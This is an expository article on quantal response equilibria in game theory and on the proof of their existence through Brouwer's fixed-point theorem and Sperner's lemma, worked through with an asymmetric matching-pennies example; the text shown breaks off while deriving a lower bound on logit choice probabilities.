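# Quantal response equilibrium and the proof that it exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem

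## What is a quantal response equilibrium?

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a prediction of how people play a game when they are prone to error. Each player is more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones, but nobody picks the best action every time. Each player also takes the others' errors into account. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. It generalises the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, in which players make no errors. Researchers have since used QRE mainly to explain laboratory experiments, where people often depart from Nash play in systematic ways.

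The errors also make it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. A player who makes no errors can switch abruptly from one action to another when the others' behaviour changes slightly, while an error-prone player shifts gradually. When all players respond gradually, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classical result of topology, guarantees an equilibrium.

### A game and its Nash equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, finitely many actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) analyses a small example called asymmetric matching pennies. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column simultaneously chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell below.

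| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Row wins if the players choose Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wins otherwise. One of Row's two wins is worth 9 and the other is worth 1, whereas in ordinary matching pennies both would be worth 1.

No pair of definite actions is stable in this game. If the players choose Up and Left, Column would rather switch to Right. Row would then switch to Down, Column back to Left, and Row back to Up. The players therefore need to be unpredictable, which they can achieve by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and the set of all such distributions is a simplex. With two actions, a single number fixes the distribution, so the simplex is the interval from 0 to 1 (with three actions it would be a triangle). Write q for the chance that Row plays Up and p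 for the chance that Column plays Left. A strategy profile is one mixed strategy for each player, here a pair (q, p), and the set of all profiles is a square with sides of length 1.

A player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If Column plays Left with chance p, Row can expect

Up: 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

Down: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

so Up is better than Down by 12p − 2. The same sum for Column gives 1 − 2q for Left and 2q − 1 for Right, and Left is better by 2 − 4q.

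A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the others play. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. A maximising player mixes two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise putting any probability on the worse one lowers the player's payoff. Row is indifferent when 12p − 2 = 0, so p = 1/6. Column is indifferent when 2 − 4q = 0, so q = 1/2. An equilibrium can't have only one player mixing, because the other player's definite action has a single best reply, which leads back into the cycle above. The game therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, q = 1/2 and p = 1/6, where Row's expected payoff is 2/3 and Column's is 0.

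Oddly, each player's probabilities in this equilibrium depend on the *other* player's payoffs, because they must keep the other player indifferent. Raising Row's payoff for Up and Left from 1 to 9 lowers Column's p from 1/2 to 1/6 but leaves Row's q at 1/2, so Nash equilibrium predicts that Row will play Up no more often than before. Row also has no incentive of its own to keep q at 1/2, since at p = 1/6 every mixture gives Row the same expected payoff of 2/3.

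### From a jump to a curve

Row's best response depends on p. If p is below 1/6, the best response is Down, so q = 0. If p is above 1/6, it is Up, so q = 1. At exactly 1/6, any q is a best response. When p rises from 0.16 to 0.17, Up goes from being worse than Down by 0.08 to being better by 0.04, and Row switches from never playing Up to always playing it. The best response depends only on the sign of the payoff difference, so an advantage of 0.04 has the same effect as an advantage of 10.

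This is hard to believe of people, and the remedy is to let the size of the difference count. A quantal response function is a rule that turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into choice probabilities. ("Quantal" refers to choice among separate options, as opposed to choice of a quantity.) It takes the place of the best response. By far the most common rule in applied work is the logit response, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of λ times its expected payoff. For a player whose actions a have expected payoffs u(a),

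P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all of that player's actions b. For Row in matching pennies this comes to

q = exp(λ(10p − 1)) / [exp(λ(10p − 1)) + exp(λ(1 − 2p))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(12p − 2))).

The precision, λ ≥ 0, sets how sharply choices respond to payoffs. The table gives Row's probability of playing Up under a best response and under logit responses with a low and a high precision.

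| Column's chance of Left (p) | Advantage of Up (12p − 2) | Best response | Logit, λ = 0.2 | Logit, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 1/12 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 1/6 | 0 | anything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

At λ = 0.2 the jump becomes a gentle slope, and Row still plays Down 12% of the time when Up is better by 10. At λ = 2 the response is an S-shaped curve that rises mostly between p = 0 and p = 1/3. It is close to the best response away from the threshold but quite different near it. Moving from p = 0.16 to p = 0.17 switches the best responder entirely from Down to Up, but it raises this Row's probability of playing Up only from 46% to 52%.

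The formula gives odds of Up against Down of exp(λ(12p − 2)) to 1. When Up pays one unit more than Down, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 for λ = 0.2 and about 7.4 to 1 for λ = 2. At λ = 0 the odds are even whatever the payoffs, so the player chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows, the odds in favour of the better action grow without limit, and the logit response approaches a best response. But for every finite λ it is still a continuous curve. With λ = 100, the same step in p from 0.16 to 0.17 takes Row from about 0.03% Up to about 98%, passing through every value in between. When two actions pay the same, the logit response gives them equal probability at every λ, whereas a best responder may mix them in any proportion.

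A value of λ means little unless the unit of payoff is known. Multiplying every payoff by 100, for example by counting in cents instead of dollars, has the same effect on the odds as multiplying λ by 100. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs has no effect, because the odds depend only on differences between payoffs.

### The equilibrium condition

So far, Row has responded to a given p. But Column also makes errors, and Column's behaviour depends on Row's. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a profile in which every player's strategy is a quantal response to the profile itself. Let ū(σ) be the expected payoffs of all the players' actions when they play the profile σ, and let Q be the players' quantal response functions taken together. In the notation of Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, a QRE is any σ for which Q(ū(σ)) = σ. A point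 that a map sends to itself is called a fixed point, so a QRE is a fixed point of the map that takes a profile, works out the expected payoffs, and returns the players' quantal responses to them. The modeller has to choose Q, and logit QRE is the case in which every response is a logit response.

For matching pennies, with the same λ for both players, the logit QRE are the pairs (q, p) that satisfy two equations at once:

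q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(12p − 2)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − 4q)))

Neither equation can be solved by itself, because each has the other's unknown on its right-hand side. Suppose, for example, that λ = 0.2 and each player expects the other to choose either action with probability 1/2. Row, facing p = 1/2, plays Up 69% of the time. Column, facing q = 1/2, is indifferent and plays Left half the time. But Column is then wrong about Row. If Column knew that Row plays Up 69% of the time, Column would reduce Left to about 46%, and if Row knew that, Row would reduce Up to about 67%. The adjustments stop only at a pair of probabilities where each player's probability is already the response to the other's.

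A QRE is an equilibrium in the sense that players' beliefs about one another are correct. Nash equilibrium also assumes that players maximise given those beliefs, and QRE drops that assumption. Row chooses imperfectly, but has correct beliefs about Column's choices and so does not expect Column to play perfectly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain that players have nothing left to learn because the choice probabilities match the beliefs behind them. Correct beliefs are a demanding assumption for people who cannot reliably pick the better of two actions, and some rival theories relax this assumption instead. In level-k models, for example, each player believes that the others think through fewer steps of reasoning. Correct beliefs are easiest to defend as an assumption when players have met the same game many times and have seen how people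 behave in it.

It also separates QRE from the cruder idea of adding random scatter to the Nash equilibrium. At the Nash profile of matching pennies, both players are indifferent, and an indifferent logit responder plays each action half the time. Row's Nash probability is already 1/2, but Column would move from 1/6 to 1/2. That gives Row a reason to favour Up, which gives Column a reason to favour Right, and so on. The Nash profile is therefore not a logit QRE at any finite λ. In some games, the players' reactions to each other's noise build up until the equilibrium is very far from Nash play.

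At λ = 0 the only logit QRE is uniform play by everyone, because payoffs have no effect on choices. For large λ a QRE can come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the logit formula has Column play Left one time in six only if Right's expected payoff is higher by (ln 5)/λ, which is about 0.8 at λ = 2 and about 0.016 at λ = 100. As λ grows, this difference shrinks toward zero, which is what it must be for Column to mix in a Nash equilibrium.

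### Where the concept came from

The idea that people choose better options more often, though not always, comes from psychology. In the experiments behind it, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They were seldom wrong when the difference was large, but were close to guessing when it was small. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a family of choice rules from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In the simplest of these rules, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities of all the options.

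With payoffs in place of intensities, someone facing options worth 1 and 2 would choose them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. This rule doesn't work for games with negative payoffs, such as matching pennies. Its probabilities also change when a constant is added to every payoff, which should make no strategic difference. For example, raising both payoffs by 10 increases the probability of the worse option from 0.33 to 0.48. Using exponentials of payoffs fixes both problems and gives the logit formula. Economists were using this formula by the 1970s to study individual decisions such as the choice of a route to work.

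In all of these applications the options had fixed values, but in a game their values depend on what the other players do. Goeree and colleagues give an example using Luce's ratio rule. Two players each choose between two locations. The first is subject to congestion and is worth V − p, where p is the chance that the other player goes there too. The second is always worth 0.5. If both players follow the ratio rule and have correct beliefs, then p = (V − p) / (V − p + 0.5). For V = 1 the solution is p = 1/2, and for V = 5/3 it is p = 2/3. As V rises, each player is more likely to choose the first location, but congestion limits the increase.

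Earlier models in game theory also allowed players to make mistakes. In work from the 1960s and 1970s, Reinhard Selten used small errors, called "trembles", to rule out implausible Nash equilibria, but these errors shrink to zero in the limit. In other models the errors persisted, but their likelihood didn't depend on how much they reduced the player's payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey used errors of this kind in 1992 to model experiments in which two players took turns choosing whether to end the game or pass on a growing sum of money.

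Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, introduced the link between errors and payoffs into game theory. He required only that the probability of a strategy never fall as its expected payoff rises. In his best-known version, which is linear, the gap between the probabilities of two actions is proportional to the gap between their payoffs, until one of the probabilities reaches zero. In matching pennies, this turns the jump in Row's response into a straight ramp. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, Row plays Up 70% of the time at p = 1/2, almost the same as under the logit response with λ = 0.2. At p = 1, Row plays Up 100% of the time under the linear response but only 88% under the logit response.

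McKelvey and Palfrey developed the general framework six years later. They took the statistical models of discrete choice that econometricians already used for individuals, applied one to each player in a finite game, and defined the equilibrium as a fixed point of the resulting responses. They proved that such an equilibrium exists and that logit QRE approach Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. They also estimated the model on data from various earlier experiments.

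## What does Brouwer's fixed-point theorem say, and why is it true?

A game has a QRE if the map from strategy profiles to quantal responses has a fixed point. The standard way to prove that a fixed point exists, without solving any equations, is to use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer (1912) proved the theorem in *Über Abbildung von Mannigfaltigkeiten* using topological methods he had developed. This section gives a more elementary proof, found by later mathematicians, that needs little more than colouring and counting.

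### The statement and its conditions

Let D be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of Euclidean space, and let f be a continuous map from D into itself. Then D contains at least one point x with f(x) = x.

Euclidean space is the set of all lists of n real numbers, for some fixed n, with the usual distance. A map f is continuous if f(y) approaches f(x) whenever y approaches x. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A cube is convex, for example, but a bowl is not. A set in Euclidean space is compact if it is bounded, meaning that it fits inside some ball, and closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Compactness matters because every sequence in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. For instance, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no limit, but its subsequence 0, 0, 0, … converges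 to 0.

The square of strategy profiles in matching pennies is nonempty, compact and convex. Daskalakis notes in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory* that the theorem needs all of its conditions. Each map below violates just one condition and has no fixed point.

| Missing condition | Set | Map | Why no point stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | A circle (the curve only) | Rotate by a quarter turn | Every point moves along the curve |
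| Closed | Numbers above 0, up to and including 1 | x/2 | Only 0 solves x/2 = x, and 0 is not in the set |
| Bounded | The whole number line | x + 1 | Every point moves one unit to the right |
| Continuous | Numbers from 0 to 1 | 1 if x ≤ 1/2, and 0 if x > 1/2 | Only 0 and 1 are possible values, and they trade places |

Two of these examples are easy to repair. Filling in the circle gives a disc, and the rotation then fixes its centre. Adding 0 to the half-open interval supplies the missing fixed point of x/2. The theorem doesn't strictly need convexity, and it fails for the circle because the circle has a hole. A solid bowl isn't convex either, but it can be reshaped continuously and reversibly into a ball, and this reshaping preserves fixed points.

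The step function is the important example for games, because a best response jumps in the same way. If the jumps are small, a weaker version of the theorem still holds. In *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions*, Adams and Frick (2025) considered maps of a ball in which every point has a neighbourhood whose image has diameter at most ε. On an interval, such a map must move some point by at most slightly more than ε/2. On a disc the bound is ε/√3, and it rises toward ε/√2 as the dimension grows. They also proved that these bounds cannot be improved. The step function in the table attains the worst case, since it jumps by 1 and moves every point by at least 1/2. The guarantee is therefore nearly worthless for a best response that jumps from one end of the interval to the other. The usual remedy is Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values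 are sets.

### One dimension

On the number line, the nonempty, compact and convex sets are the closed intervals [a, b], including single points, where a = b. Let f be a continuous map from [a, b] into itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x, which is how far f moves x to the right. Since f(a) and f(b) lie in the interval, f(a) ≥ a and f(b) ≤ b, so g(a) ≥ 0 and g(b) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(x) = 0 for some x in [a, b], and therefore f(x) = x.

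The cosine, for example, maps the interval [0, 1] into itself. It moves 0 to the right by 1 and moves 1 to the left by about 0.46, so it must leave some point fixed. That point is about 0.739.

The intermediate value theorem requires that the number line have no gaps. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* (Minagawa, 2025) gives an example on the rational numbers from 1 to 2. The map sends every rational below √2 to 2 and every rational above √2 to 1. It is continuous on the rationals because it jumps only at √2, which is irrational, but it has no fixed point. Any proof of Brouwer's theorem therefore has to use the completeness of the real numbers.

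The argument from signs does not work in two dimensions. On a line, a map can move a point only left or right, and a displacement that changes continuously from one to the other must pass through zero. In the plane, the displacement can point in any direction, so it can turn from left to right through "up" without ever being zero. A proof in two dimensions must therefore rule out a continuous map whose displacement turns in this way and is never zero.

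### Sperner's lemma

Brouwer's theorem can be proved from a fact about colouring triangles, which Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. According to *Sperner's lemma, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and cohomology* (2009), Sperner wanted to prove other theorems of Brouwer's, such as the invariance of dimension, and his paper doesn't mention the fixed-point theorem. Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz used his result to prove it in *Ein Beweis des Fixpunktsatzes für n-dimensionale Simplexe* (1929).

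The points (x₁, x₂, x₃) whose coordinates are nonnegative and sum to 1 form a triangle. This triangle is also the set of mixed strategies of a player with three actions. Corner 1 is the point (1, 0, 0), corner 2 is (0, 1, 0) and corner 3 is (0, 0, 1). On the side between corners 1 and 2, x₃ is zero.

We cut the triangle into small triangles so that any two of them share a whole side, a single corner or nothing. We give every corner of every small triangle one of the colours 1, 2 and 3, but a point whose coordinate xᵢ is zero may not have colour i. Corner 1 of the big triangle must then have colour 1, since its other coordinates are zero, and likewise for corners 2 and 3. Points on the side between corners 1 and 2 have colour 1 or 2. Points in the interior may have any colour.

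Sperner's lemma states that an odd number of the small triangles have corners of all three colours. In particular, there is at least one.

The proof begins with a walk along the side from corner 1 to corner 2. The colours start at 1, end at 2 and are never 3, so each change is between 1 and 2. An even number of changes would lead back to 1, so the number of changes is odd. Joel Shapiro, in notes included in the course text *Brouwer's fixed point theorem*, pictures the big triangle as a house and the small triangles as its rooms. An edge of a small triangle is a door if one end has colour 1 and the other has colour 2. The side between corners 1 and 2 therefore has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none, because one lacks colour 1 and the other lacks colour 2.

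We now add up the number of doors in each room. This counts a door between two rooms twice and a door in the outer wall once. The number of outer doors is odd, so the total is odd. A room whose corners have all three colours has one door, a room with colours 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none. The rooms with two doors contribute an even number to the total, so the number of three-coloured rooms must be odd.

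The same picture shows how to find a three-coloured room. Suppose we enter the house through an outside door and keep leaving each room by its second door, if it has one. The walk can't revisit a room, because each room it passes through has only the door it came in by and the door it left by. It ends either in a room with a single door, which is three-coloured, or back outside. Each walk that ends outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends inside.

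### From colours to a fixed point

Let f be a continuous map from the triangle into itself, and write f₁(v), f₂(v) and f₃(v) for the coordinates of f(v). The map itself supplies the colouring. If f leaves some corner of a small triangle where it is, the search is over. Otherwise, look at how f changes the coordinates of each corner v. The coordinates of v sum to 1, and so do those of f(v), so f can't raise some coordinates without lowering others. Colour v with the number of a coordinate that f lowers. (If it lowers two, take the smaller number.)

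This colouring obeys Sperner's rule because f can't lower a coordinate that is already zero. The proof has not used continuity yet.

We can try the method on the map f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₃, x₁, x₂), which turns the triangle by a third of a full turn and fixes only the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Joining the midpoints of the three sides makes four small triangles with six corners in all.

| Point v | f(v) | Coordinate that falls | Colour |
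|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | x₁ | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | x₂ | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | x₃ | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | x₁ | 1 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | x₂ | 2 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | x₃ | 3 |

The three midpoints have colours 1, 2 and 3, so the middle triangle is three-coloured. It is the only such triangle, and it contains the centre. The walk starts at the only outside door, which joins (0, 1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). It crosses one room, whose corners have colours 1, 2 and 2, and reaches the middle triangle.

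To see why a three-coloured triangle is near a fixed point, let its corners p, q and r have colours 1, 2 and 3. Then f lowers the first coordinate of p, the second coordinate of q and the third coordinate of r. If the triangle is tiny, p, q and r are almost the same point, and by continuity so are their images. So f can hardly raise any coordinate of p, and since the changes must sum to zero, it can hardly lower any either.

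To make this exact, suppose that no coordinate varies by more than δ within the small triangle, and that no coordinate of f varies by more than ε there. Then

f₂(p) − p₂ = [f₂(q) − q₂] + [f₂(p) − f₂(q)] + [q₂ − p₂] < 0 + ε + δ.

The same calculation with r in place of q gives f₃(p) − p₃ < ε + δ, and f₁(p) − p₁ is negative because p has colour 1. The three changes sum to zero and each is less than ε + δ, so each is greater than −2(ε + δ). So f moves p by less than 2(ε + δ) in every coordinate.

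Both ε and δ can be as small as we like. A continuous map on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so for any ε a single δ works everywhere in the triangle. With a fine enough subdivision, the point p is therefore almost fixed. For the rotation, the corners of the three-coloured triangle around the centre move by 1/2 in some coordinates when each side has two segments, by 1/4 when it has four and by 1/8 when it has eight. But subdivision alone gives only nearly fixed points here, because no power of 2 is divisible by 3 and so no corner is ever the centre, however often the segments are halved.

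The last step is to take a limit. We choose finer and finer subdivisions and pick a colour-1 corner from a three-coloured triangle in each one. This gives a sequence of points p¹, p², p³, … for which the distance between pᵏ and f(pᵏ) shrinks to zero. Since the original triangle is compact, some subsequence converges to a point x* in it. By continuity, the images along that subsequence converge to f(x*). They also converge to x*, because the distance between each point and its image shrinks to zero, so f(x*) = x*.

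### More dimensions and several players

The mixed strategies of a player with four actions form a tetrahedron, and those of a player with n + 1 actions form an n-dimensional simplex. The same proof works with one colour for each coordinate. In a tetrahedron the rooms are small tetrahedra, and a door is a triangular face whose corners have colours 1, 2 and 3. The number of doors in the outer wall is odd by the lemma for triangles, and the rest of the count is the same as before. *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, by Jiang and Leyton-Brown, gives this argument for every dimension, using induction on the dimension.

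Subdividing a tetrahedron takes some care, because cutting off its four corners leaves an octahedron in the middle rather than another tetrahedron. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) uses barycentric subdivision, which works in every dimension. This method adds a point at the centre of every edge, every face and the whole body, then joins them up. A triangle becomes six smaller ones. In n dimensions, each round shrinks the pieces to at most n/(n + 1) of their former size, so enough rounds make them as small as desired.

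With several players, the set of strategy profiles is a product of simplices, which is usually not a simplex. In matching pennies, for example, it is a square. The theorem for simplices still implies the result for this set, and for every nonempty, compact and convex set C. Let f be a continuous map from C into itself, let T be a large simplex containing C, and let r map each point of T to the nearest point of C. There is only one nearest point because C is convex, so the midpoint between two candidates would also lie in C and would be nearer still. The map r is continuous and sends each point of C to itself. Applying r and then f gives a continuous map from T into itself, which has a fixed point x = f(r(x)). Since x is a value of f, it lies in C. So r(x) = x, and therefore f(x) = x.

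More direct methods exist for products of simplices. Jiang and Leyton-Brown shrink the product until it fits inside a simplex of the same dimension, then stretch it along rays from an interior point until it fills the simplex. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, instead put all the players' probabilities in one list and rescale it to sum to 1. A profile (q, p) of matching pennies becomes (q/2, (1 − q)/2, p/2, (1 − p)/2), a point of a tetrahedron. To go back, they divide each player's block of numbers by its total. Some points of the tetrahedron give one player a total of zero, so before dividing they move such points slightly toward the uniform distribution.

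Lyu and Li wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 4,768 lines long and runs from the counting argument to Nash's theorem. It uses a lemma by the economist Herbert Scarf that is related to Sperner's and has its own version of the rooms and doors.

### Where the proof stops being constructive

Every step of the proof before the limit is finite. Given a subdivision and a way to calculate f, one can colour the corners and walk to a three-coloured triangle. The proof then shows that some subsequence of these triangles converges, but it gives no rule for choosing one. If a map has several fixed points, the three-coloured triangles may lie near one of them for some subdivisions and near another for others. One can't tell from the first thousand triangles which region will contain infinitely many of them.

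A cleverer choice of subsequence cannot always remove this difficulty. The survey *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) reports that in 2008 Le Roux and Ziegler found a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that a program can generate, but from which no program can pick out a convergent subsequence.

In two or more dimensions, no proof of Brouwer's theorem can give a general way to compute a fixed point. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, describes a map of the square that Baigger constructed in 1985, building on Orevkov's 1963 work. A program can calculate the map to any desired accuracy, but no program can do the same for both coordinates of any of its fixed points, even though they fill whole horizontal and vertical lines across the square. This rules out any general procedure that turns a description of f into an exact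 fixed point, though maps that arise in practice need not behave like Baigger's, which was built for this purpose.

In *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, Kawai (2026) proved in a weak system of constructive mathematics that every uniformly continuous map from a simplex to itself moves some points by as little as one likes. He also proved that, in this system, the step to an exact fixed point is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each fork contains an infinite path. Such a tree arises when one repeatedly halves the square and crosses off each piece as soon as a calculation shows that f moves all of its points. Some piece always remains, so the tree of remaining pieces is infinite, and an infinite path through it closes in on a fixed point. But at each fork one has to choose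 a half that will never be crossed off, and no finite calculation can confirm that.

Brouwer became the leading advocate of intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that requires a proof of existence to show how to construct the object. His own proof of the fixed-point theorem does not do this.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be more. The map x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has two fixed points, and the identity map fixes every point.

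The theorem also gives no information about where a fixed point lies, and a small change in the map can move it a long way. For a small number t, let f move every x below 1/3 up to 1/3 and every x above 2/3 down to 2/3, and then add t to the result. If t = 0.01, the only fixed point is about 0.677. If t = −0.01, it is about 0.323. At t = 0, every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is fixed. Someone who knows only that the first million decimal places of t are zero still can't tell which end of that range the fixed point is near. So although every computable map of an interval has a computable fixed point, as Potgieter notes, no single procedure finds one for every such map.

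A point that f hardly moves may also be far from any fixed point. On the interval [0, 1], the map x + 0.001(1 − x) moves 0 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1, at the far end. So when a search based on Sperner's lemma stops at a point that f hardly moves, that point approximately solves f(x) = x but may be far from any exact solution.

Finally, the theorem doesn't provide a quick way of finding a fixed point. The obvious method is to start somewhere and apply f repeatedly. This works for a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, but continuity alone isn't enough. Under the rotation of the triangle, a point that starts at corner 1 moves to corner 2, then to corner 3, then back to corner 1, and never gets any closer to the centre. The walk through the rooms always reaches a three-coloured triangle, but it may have to cross a great many rooms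 first. *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* (Farina, 2024) points out that even for a map that never increases distances, the number of grid steps along each side has to grow in proportion to the accuracy required. Each further decimal digit multiplies the number of steps by ten and the number of small triangles by a hundred.

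## How does Brouwer's theorem prove that a quantal response equilibrium exists?

A QRE is a fixed point of the map from strategy profiles to quantal responses, so proving that one exists consists almost entirely of checking that this map meets the conditions of Brouwer's theorem. McKelvey and Palfrey proved existence this way in 1995. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) proves the logit case in four sentences. The version below is longer because it includes the reasons.

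### The proof

Brouwer's theorem implies that every finite game with n players has at least one logit QRE when each player i has a finite precision λᵢ ≥ 0. The precisions may differ from player to player.

1. The set of strategy profiles is nonempty, compact and convex. A player with J actions has as mixed strategies all lists of J nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The uniform distribution is one such list, so the simplex is nonempty. No entry lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so the simplex is bounded. If a sequence of these lists converges, the entries of the limit are still nonnegative and still sum to 1, so the simplex is closed. Any weighted average of two distributions is again a distribution, so it is convex. A profile puts n such lists side by side, and the product of the simplices inherits each property, because one can check it player by player.

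2. Expected payoffs are continuous functions of the profile. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination of actions s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is the product of the players' probabilities for those actions. Player i's expected payoff, in the form that Lyu and Li use, is the sum over all combinations s of σ₁(s₁) · σ₂(s₂) · … · σₙ(sₙ) · uᵢ(s), where uᵢ(s) is the payoff in the game's table. This is a polynomial in the probabilities. For Row in matching pennies it comes to 12qp − 2q − 2p + 1. To get the expected payoff of a single action, give that action probability 1. Setting q = 1 leaves 10p − 1 for Up, and setting q = 0 leaves 1 − 2p for Down. Polynomials are continuous, and the sum has finitely many terms because the game is finite.

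3. The logit response is a continuous function of the expected payoffs. The numerator, exp(λu(a)), is continuous and positive. The denominator is a sum of finitely many such terms, so it is continuous and never zero, and a quotient of continuous functions is continuous wherever its denominator isn't zero. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language models, makes the same check under the assumption that the temperature stays above some positive number, which in terms of λ means that the precision has a finite ceiling. An exact best response fails at this step, because it jumps.

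4. Together, the responses send profiles to profiles. Let F(σ) be the list of all players' logit responses to the profile σ. Each player's part of the list contains positive numbers that sum to 1, since the logit formula divides every term by their total. Each part is therefore a mixed strategy, and F(σ) is a profile. F is continuous because it applies one continuous function (step 3) to the result of another (step 2).

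5. Brouwer's theorem gives a profile σ* with F(σ*) = σ*. Write uᵢ(a, σ*) for player i's expected payoff from action a when the others play their parts of σ*. Then for every player i and every action a, σ*ᵢ(a) = exp(λᵢuᵢ(a, σ*)) / Σ exp(λᵢuᵢ(b, σ*)), where the sum runs over player i's actions b. This is the definition of a logit QRE, so the proof is complete.

Step 5 uses Brouwer's theorem for products of simplices, the form that Lyu and Li proved in Lean. The proof doesn't depend on the size of λ, so it holds for both λ = 0.2 and λ = 1,000.

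### All players at once

A player's quantal response takes the other players' strategies as its input and returns the player's own strategy, so applying Brouwer's theorem to one player's continuous response does not prove that an equilibrium exists. In matching pennies, for example, Row's response turns Column's p into Row's q. It is easy to miss that the input and output belong to different players because p and q are both numbers between 0 and 1.

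Applying Brouwer's theorem to Row's response alone at λ = 1 would mean solving x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(12x − 2))). The only solution is about 0.99995. As a strategy profile, this means that Row plays Up and Column plays Left almost every time, so Column almost always loses. With the same precision, Column would respond to this Row strategy by playing Left only 12% of the time. If Row had three actions and Column two, Row's response would map an interval to a triangle, so the equation wouldn't make sense.

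The map in the proof acts on all players' strategies together. In matching pennies, it takes the pair (q, p) to the pair consisting of Row's response to p and Column's response to q. Both responses are probabilities, so the map sends the unit square into itself.

With two players, a shortcut is to combine their response functions into one. The combined function takes a strategy for Row, finds Column's response to it, and returns Row's response to that. It maps Row's simplex to itself, and any fixed point, paired with Column's response to it, is a QRE. This doesn't generally work with three or more players, because each player's response depends on the strategies of all the others at once.

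In a symmetric game, where all players have the same actions and face the same payoffs, one player's response is enough to prove that a symmetric equilibrium exists. Suppose that everyone else plays the mixed strategy x. The remaining player's response b(x) is a distribution over the same actions, so b maps a single simplex into itself, and it is continuous for the reasons already given. By Brouwer's theorem, b(x) = x for some x, and the profile in which everyone plays that x is a QRE. Every finite symmetric game therefore has a symmetric logit QRE, provided that all players have the same precision.

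In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues use this argument for games with two actions, where x is a single number. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma from an experiment by Andreoni and Miller. Two players who cooperate get 7 each, and two who defect get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. When the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays 7p and defecting pays 12p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is worse by 4 + p. The symmetric logit QRE is the solution of

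p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(4 + p))),

which is about 0.16 for λ = 0.4.

This method can't find asymmetric equilibria. In a battle of the sexes game, which the primer takes from an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, each player either insists or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, the one who insists gets 6 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. At λ = 2, each player gives way about 30% of the time in the symmetric QRE. But the game also has a QRE in which one player gives way 98% of the time and the other less than once in 100,000 games, and another with the roles swapped. All three are fixed points of the joint map F, but only the symmetric one is a fixed point of the one-player map b.

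### A floor under every probability

The exponential function is always positive, so every entry of F(σ) is positive. A logit QRE satisfies F(σ) = σ, so it gives every action of every player a positive probability.

A slightly longer calculation shows how large the probability must be. Consider a player with J actions, and let R be the difference between the highest and the lowest payoff that this player can receive in the game. Expected payoffs are averages of these payoffs, so the expected payoffs of two actions never differ by more than R. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(λu(a)) gives

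P(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(λ(u(b) − u(a)))),

where the sum now runs over the J − 1 actions b other than a. Each term is at most exp(λR), so

P(a) ≥ 1 / (1 + (J − 1)exp(λR)).

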